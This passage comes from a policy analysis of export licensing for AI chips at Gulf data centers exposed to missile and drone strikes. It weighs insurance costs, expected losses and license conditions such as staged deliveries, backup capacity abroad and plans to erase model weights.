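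Atalan, in *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (2026), predicts that future AI deals will come with security guarantees, defense cooperation and stricter political conditions. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* predicts that compute will tie Washington to the Gulf much more closely than current American doctrine reflects. The July 2026 rule for the UAE does not fit Atalan's forecast of stricter conditions. It dropped the security conditions on earlier shipments, and Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return.

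BIS could carry out the first two ideas through licensing, by limiting the chips at an exposed site or requiring a defense plan. It could not promise that American forces would defend the site. That decision belongs to the president and Congress, and it would be a larger commitment than supplying the chips. A guarantee might deter Iran, but it could also make the site a more attractive target for an enemy that wants to embarrass the United States.

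### Whether owners and insurers already price the risk

Companies lose money when a missile hits their data center, so they have a reason to consider the danger without any help from BIS. The financial model in *The Compute Coalition* supports this. For a 100-megawatt data center, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how the war changes the UAE's lifetime value compared with the United States:

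| Scenario | Delay | Extra construction cost, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | UAE compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% ahead |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% behind |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% behind |

The site that ranked first among the model's ten countries before the war falls to sixth if the war is long. The model's insurance costs may be too low. The same paper cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. An owner that had to insure its full capital cost at that price every year would pay five times as much for insurance as in the long-war scenario.

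But an insurance premium reflects only the losses the policy covers. A payout compensates the owner, but not a government whose services stop. Abu Dhabi's government platform, TAMM, handles more than 10 million transactions a year and relies on cloud and AI systems from Microsoft and G42. If such systems had no backup, residents would suffer much of the harm from an outage. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College make the same point about every organization that relies on a shared data center.

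The owner also would not bear all the harm if an enemy captured the site. Insurance might cover the lost servers, but the enemy would still have the chips and any model weights it could read from the disks. If American or Emirati forces have to defend the site, taxpayers pay for the interceptors and soldiers risk their lives.

Financing can widen the gap between the company's risk and everyone else's. Soliman explains that Gulf states often provide the capital for American cloud companies' projects, which greatly reduces the companies' exposure. A company may then accept a site it would reject if it were spending its own money.

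These costs justify some government role, but BIS might still judge the danger badly, and unlike an insurer, it wouldn't lose money if it did. BIS gave the UAE better access to chips partly because the UAE had helped in the war, which suggests that political considerations could easily outweigh a risk assessment. Published criteria and a formal opinion from the Defense Department would make such a decision harder to hide.

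### Whether refusal would hand the market to China

CSIS regards China as a viable alternative supplier of AI infrastructure and platforms for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. China offers good open models and attaches fewer conditions to its chips, but it has few to spare. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips at 1–4% of the American total in 2025 and expected only 1–2% in 2026. A Gulf state that lost access to Nvidia could buy Chinese software and some Chinese processors, but not enough processors to fill a 5-gigawatt campus.

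This reply will be weaker if Chinese production grows, and the Export Control Reform Act states that controls by one country are less effective when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere.

China's chip shortage also makes captured chips more valuable to it. Vogt and Kollars think new AI data centers in southern Taiwan could give an invading army a reason to seize the area and keep the equipment intact. If China captured such a site, an American supplier might count it as a lost customer, but the United States would also face a better-equipped rival.

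The United States could refuse a license for one site and still approve chips for the same buyer at another. The Emirati investment company MGX, for example, is already backing a data center venture in France worth more than $30 billion. Washington could approve more chips for Emirati use there while limiting the number in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would lose some local jobs and control, and might resent the decision, but it would have less reason to turn to Huawei than if it got no chips at all.

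### Whether refusal would reward the attacker

If the United States stopped sending chips after Iran bombed a data center, Iran would have used a few drones to secure a halt in exports that it could not get by negotiation. Other governments would learn that threats work. The attacked partner would also feel abandoned, and the EU's guidance on criterion four reflects a similar concern for victims of aggression.

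This is a serious problem for any rule that responds to an attack by cutting off a country, but less so if BIS sets the criteria in advance and applies them to individual sites. If missile range were already part of the assessment, one more Iranian strike could not change the outcome much. BIS could also let the partner keep its total allowance of chips and place some of them abroad, so that an attack would not reduce its future compute.

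Leaving everything in place can reward an attacker too. The more of a country's compute is on one campus, the more an enemy gains by destroying it, and the more pressure the country's allies face to defend it. Moving computing out of range can be part of resisting an attack, as it was in Ukraine. A week before the full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's parliament passed a law that let the government store data in clouds abroad. Copies outside the country helped public services keep running after Russian missiles began to hit Ukrainian data centers.

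## A worked license decision for a site within missile range

Suppose a company wants to import 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a new 100-megawatt data center within range of an enemy's drones and missiles. The quantity is realistic, since Commerce approved that many chips for each of G42 and Humain in November 2025, and by Just Security's ratio they would fill a data center of that size. Assume also that the company has no Chinese parent and no large Chinese customers.

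### Who would have to apply

If the company is G42 and the site is in Abu Dhabi, BIS receives no application. G42 is on the list BIS published in the Federal Register in July 2026, so it can import the chips without a license as long as every end user is on the list too. But G42's exemption expires on April 6, 2027, and a data center of this size takes about a year to go from first operation to full power. If G42 started importing in January and BIS did not renew the exemption, most of the chips would arrive after the deadline and need a license.

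A South Korean company building north of Seoul would not have to apply either, although North Korean artillery could hit the site. South Korea is in Group A:5 and outside Group D, and it isn't one of the five countries that Morrison Foerster lists as newly needing licenses.

A Saudi company building near Riyadh needs a license because Saudi Arabia is in D:4. Under the 2023 policy, officials would start from a presumption of approval. The site would also be at risk of attack. In October 2026, drones and missiles hit Saudi international airports and reportedly killed several people (Sellers 2026, *Multiple fatalities reported as drones, missiles hit Saudi international airports*).

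BIS can therefore attach conditions only in the Saudi case, so the rest of the example follows that application.

### The expected loss

An official could start with the average yearly cost of attacks:

expected yearly loss = yearly chance of a damaging strike × share of the site destroyed × value of the site

The value has two parts, and the first is the cost of construction. Middle East AI News's *UAE could invest billions of dollars in overseas data centres* cites estimates from the consultancy Turner & Townsend of $10 per watt in Saudi Arabia and $8.35 in the UAE. At $10 per watt, the building, power supply and cooling for 100 megawatts cost $1 billion.

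The chips, servers and network cost more than the rest of the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite two estimates of such equipment's share of a data center's capital cost, one of about 80% and one of around 70%. At 75%, the equipment would cost $3 billion and the whole site $4 billion. The equipment cost works out to about $86,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network. Commerce's valuation of its Qatar agreement implies at least $67,000 per chip, so the 75% assumption is plausible but may be high. The whole site would cost $3.3 billion at 70% and $5 billion at 80%.

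*Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored* (Dalatey, 2026) provides the best evidence for the share of a site destroyed. It reports that Amazon lost its Bahrain facility and one of its three UAE zones. Losing a third of a site or all of it is therefore realistic, and half is a reasonable middle case. However, a company can lose access to a zone without every server in it being destroyed.

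The chance of a strike is the hardest input to estimate. The National (2025) reported that the UAE had at least 17 data centers in May 2025. Drones directly struck two of them in March 2026, which gives a crude estimate of about 12% for a site's chance of being struck in a year of war. Both sites belonged to Amazon, and Iran may have had reasons to pick them that would not apply to a Saudi company. In a long peace, the yearly chance could be well below 1%.

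| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips | 35,000 | Assumed |
| Building, power and cooling | $1 billion | Calculated from a published price per watt |
| Chips, servers and network | $3 billion | Assumed to be 75% of capital cost |
| Share of the site destroyed | One third, half or all | Assumed, half as the main case |
| Yearly chance of a damaging strike | 0.1% to 12% | Assumed |

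These inputs give the following expected losses per year:

| Yearly chance of a strike | A third destroyed | Half destroyed | All destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.3 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| 1% | $13 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 5% | $67 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| 12% | $160 million | $240 million | $480 million |

The expected loss depends far more on the chance of a strike than on the other inputs. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 12% multiplies the expected loss by 120, while the uncertainty about the site's value changes it by less than half.

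The table leaves out lost revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt Blackwell site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. If we also assume that half the site is out of service for a year, the owner would lose up to $1.2 billion in revenue on top of $2 billion in property. At a 1% yearly chance of this loss, the expected yearly loss rises from $20 million to as much as $32 million.

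### What war insurance costs and covers

An insurance premium offers a check on these guesses, because it is somebody's price for the same risk. If a policy covers the whole loss, the owner breaks even when the premium equals the expected loss. The value of the site appears on both sides and cancels out:

break-even chance = premium rate ÷ share destroyed

A premium of 0.5% of capital cost therefore breaks even when the annual chance of losing half the site is 0.5% ÷ 50% = 1%. For the Saudi site, that premium is $20 million a year. If the chance is higher than 1%, the owner pays less than the expected loss. Insurers have to cover their costs and earn a profit, so an insurer that charges 0.5% probably thinks the chance is lower than 1%.

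Actual prices have moved much further than that. Before the war, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gave rates of 0.025% to 0.05% a year for stable Gulf states. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon gave a higher prewar price of $250,000 for $100 million of cover, or 0.25%. *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the same policy cost $5 million by April 2026. For a $4 billion site, a $100 million policy would pay out in full after any strike that did at least $100 million of damage. At the $5 million price, it breaks even if the yearly chance of such a strike is 5%.

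The amount of cover available is a bigger problem than the price. Peiser said that data center developers could buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single property before the war, but only about $100 million in April. If a strike destroyed half the Saudi site, a $100 million policy would pay for 5% of the damage and leave the owner with a loss of $1.9 billion.

In Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*, an executive at the broker WTW says insurers still offer cover, but in smaller amounts, on tighter terms and at higher rates. They limit how much they sell partly because one night of missile strikes could damage many of the buildings they cover.

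Large data centers are hard to insure even in peacetime. Lenders want policies that cover the full cost of construction, but insurers can offer only a fraction of that coverage at competitive rates, according to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026). A Saudi company that depends on bank loans might therefore get its license and still be unable to build.

Governments could fill some of the gap. During the war, the United States announced a $20 billion insurance program through the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency. But that program covers ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz (Morgan Lewis, *War Insurance in the Middle East*, 2026). The agency's older political risk insurance covers political violence against investments, typically in emerging markets, so a data center in a wealthy Gulf state might not qualify.

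### How the war changes the return on a data center

Two Just Security authors helped build the financial model in Carnegie's *The Compute Coalition*. The model adds up the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt Blackwell data center over twelve years, plus its value at the end, and discounts future money at about 6% a year. Its short-war scenario assumes a six-month delay, a 10% increase in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and a 0.5% insurance premium. Under those assumptions, the UAE site falls from 3.5% ahead of a US one to about 1.7% behind.

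Most of that change comes from the delay. A rough reconstruction shows why:

| Change | Rough cost over the site's life |
|---|---|
| Six-month delay (the model's figure for a US site) | $353 million |
| 10% on $835 million of construction | $84 million |
| 0.5% yearly premium on about $3.3 billion, for twelve years | $140 million |

The reconstruction totals $577 million. The model's result is a drop of 5.2% of the value of a US site, or about $520 million for a site worth roughly $10 billion. The two figures are close, although the reconstruction leaves out taxes and uses a US figure for the delay. The delay costs more than the insurance because a late data center misses months of revenue while its chips are newest and earn the most.

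At April's prices, the model's premium would have bought cover for only a tenth of the site, assuming an insurer would have sold that much. An owner that carries the rest of the risk itself should count the expected loss as a cost. With a 12% chance each year of losing half the site, the expected loss is 6% of capital cost a year, or twelve times the model's premium.

A second comparison suggests that the Gulf had little advantage to lose. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimates that the total cost of a 100-megawatt site is about the same in the two countries. The estimate leaves out differences in how quickly large sites can connect to the grid, whereas Carnegie attributes most of the Emirati advantage to faster construction. GovAI and Carnegie both call their estimates tentative, and neither covers Saudi Arabia. But if the costs are that close, even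 a modest war premium could decide where a company builds.

### Conditions that limit what a strike can destroy

Under existing law, the Bureau of Industry and Security could probably attach conditions about war to a license, and its H200 rule for China shows how detailed those conditions could be.

The simplest condition would be to stage the shipments. BIS could license four deliveries of 8,750 chips, each delivery worth about $750 million including equipment, and review the danger before each one. If a strike destroyed half the site after the first delivery, the owner would lose about $875 million instead of $2 billion. Staging would cost little if the deliveries kept pace with construction, since the site needs about a year to fill anyway. If the reviews delayed the whole project by three months, the cost would be about $178 million, based on the model's figure for a US site. Staging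 would offer no protection after the last delivery, when the data center would still be exposed for years. Officials might also approve the later stages automatically to avoid offending Saudi Arabia.

Reserve capacity abroad would do more to protect the people who depend on the site than to protect its chips. BIS could require a contract for moving essential systems abroad, like the one Marks proposes in Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). Renting 3,500 chips, a tenth of the site's capacity, to keep on standby all year would cost about $307 million at Carnegie's assumed price of $10 per chip-hour, fifteen times the $20 million insurance premium. The applicant could instead reserve a few hundred chips for hospitals and payment systems, or buy the right to displace another customer's less urgent work.

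Some applicants already have capacity abroad. G42 has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*. G42 could easily meet this condition, but it doesn't need a license.

The reserve could fail because Saudi law requires certain data to stay in the country. ORF Middle East, a think tank, recommends that Gulf states approve emergency transfers in advance, and BIS could ask for proof of that approval before the first delivery. The reserve could also fail if several Gulf companies had contracts for the same spare chips and all needed them at the same time.

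BIS could also give advance permission to move the chips to a named country, such as Germany. The country lists would probably allow a Saudi company to send them there without a new license, but the conditions of its original license might forbid it. Settling this beforehand would take BIS almost no work and save the company weeks of waiting in a crisis.

The physical move would be much harder. Nvidia's 72-processor racks weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, so 35,000 chips would fill nearly 490 racks weighing more than 650 tonnes. Moving them would take several flights by large cargo aircraft, and the October attacks hit the airports those aircraft would use. The destination would also need a building with 100 megawatts of power and liquid cooling. Advance permission would therefore be most useful for redirecting chips that had not yet left the factory, or for moving surviving chips during a ceasefire.

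### Conditions on users, model weights and damage reports

BIS could limit the harm to civilians by requiring the Saudi company to keep military users out of the building. If the armed forces wanted 5 megawatts of computing, a separate building for it would cost about $50 million at $10 per watt, not counting the chips.

Housing military computers separately can reduce the risk of attack on the main site only if the enemy knows about the separation and believes it. A Saudi promise to Washington would probably not persuade Iran, and the Saudi army might not want to reveal where its computers are. Cloud software can also move a military program into the civilian building in seconds, so BIS would need audits as well as a promise.

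A plan to erase the model weights could keep them from an enemy who captures the site. The operator could store the weights only in encrypted form and keep the key in a separate device. Destroying the key would make the stored copies unreadable, and cutting the power would clear the working copies from the chips' memory. With a backup abroad, the company would not lose the weights permanently. The plan would cost little, but a hacker could trigger the erasure, or a panicked employee could do so by mistake. Staff might also flee before triggering it, or soldiers might arrive while the machines were still running.

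This condition would do less good in Saudi Arabia, where BIS could impose it, than in Taiwan, where a local company needs no license for the chips. Iranian missiles can reach Riyadh, but an Iranian army is unlikely to occupy it, while capture is a more serious danger in Taiwan. A chip license is also one of the few places left to set terms about model weights, because the November 2026 rule removed the separate export control on them, according to Morrison Foerster.

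Finally, BIS could require reports of damaged or missing chips, for example a first estimate within three days of an attack and a count by serial number within 90 days. Inspections and location checks could support the count. The reports would help BIS distinguish destroyed chips from stolen ones and decide whether to license replacements. The company would need little more than staff time to prepare them. But the 90 days might pass before staff could safely enter the building, and a dishonest owner could sell chips and report them as destroyed. The reports could also show an enemy what its missiles had hit, so BIS would have to keep them confidential.

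### What BIS cannot do through a license

A license cannot protect the site from missiles, because only governments can provide air defense. BIS could ask the company for a letter from the Saudi defense ministry describing the protection it will provide. If the ministry later moved its interceptors to an oil terminal, the company could not stop it, and punishing the company would not restore the site's protection.

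BIS also has no practical way to recall chips once they are in Riyadh, though it can stop later deliveries, refuse the next application or penalize a company that breaks its conditions. Its May 2026 guidance let data centers keep using even chips that might have arrived without a valid license, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

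### Evidence for approval, refusal or delay

The owner's expected loss from a strike is a poor reason to delay the whole project. At a 12% yearly chance of a strike, a six-month delay avoids about a 6% chance of losing $3.2 billion in property and revenue, an expected saving of $192 million. The delay would cost about $353 million if the US figure holds for Saudi Arabia, so waiting would save the owner money only if the yearly chance of a strike exceeded roughly 22%. Harms to other people, which the owner's calculation leaves out, are stronger reasons for caution.

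Approving all 35,000 chips would be easiest to justify if the essential services had a reserve abroad that had passed a test and any military users were in another building. Insurance prices could show whether the danger had fallen. If premiums returned to about 0.25% a year and insurers offered billions of dollars of cover for a single site, that would be better evidence than a government's assurance that the region is safe.

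Continued construction is weaker evidence of safety. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that state-backed companies in the UAE have kept building even though data centers have been targeted repeatedly. This suggests that Gulf governments are willing to accept the risk, but it doesn't help much in judging how large that risk is.

It would make sense for BIS to refuse the license if the applicant planned to run a hospital network or an army's targeting system on the site with no backup, and would not change the plan. It would also make sense if the applicant refused to identify its users, since BIS could not then judge who would be harmed. Missile danger alone would be a weak reason to refuse a commercial site whose customers can wait, especially when South Korean companies face a comparable danger and don't need a license.

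Delaying a decision is useful when officials expect to learn something by a particular date. They might wait three months for a reserve contract, or for the Saudi government to install defenses it has already bought. Waiting for the Middle East to become peaceful has no end date, so it amounts to a refusal.

In December 2026, with the United States and Iran still trading strikes, the best decision would be to license the first 8,750 chips for commercial work that can stop and restart. Training a model is suitable if the company saves copies of the partly trained model abroad. BIS could then release the other deliveries as the company met the conditions on reserve capacity and military users.
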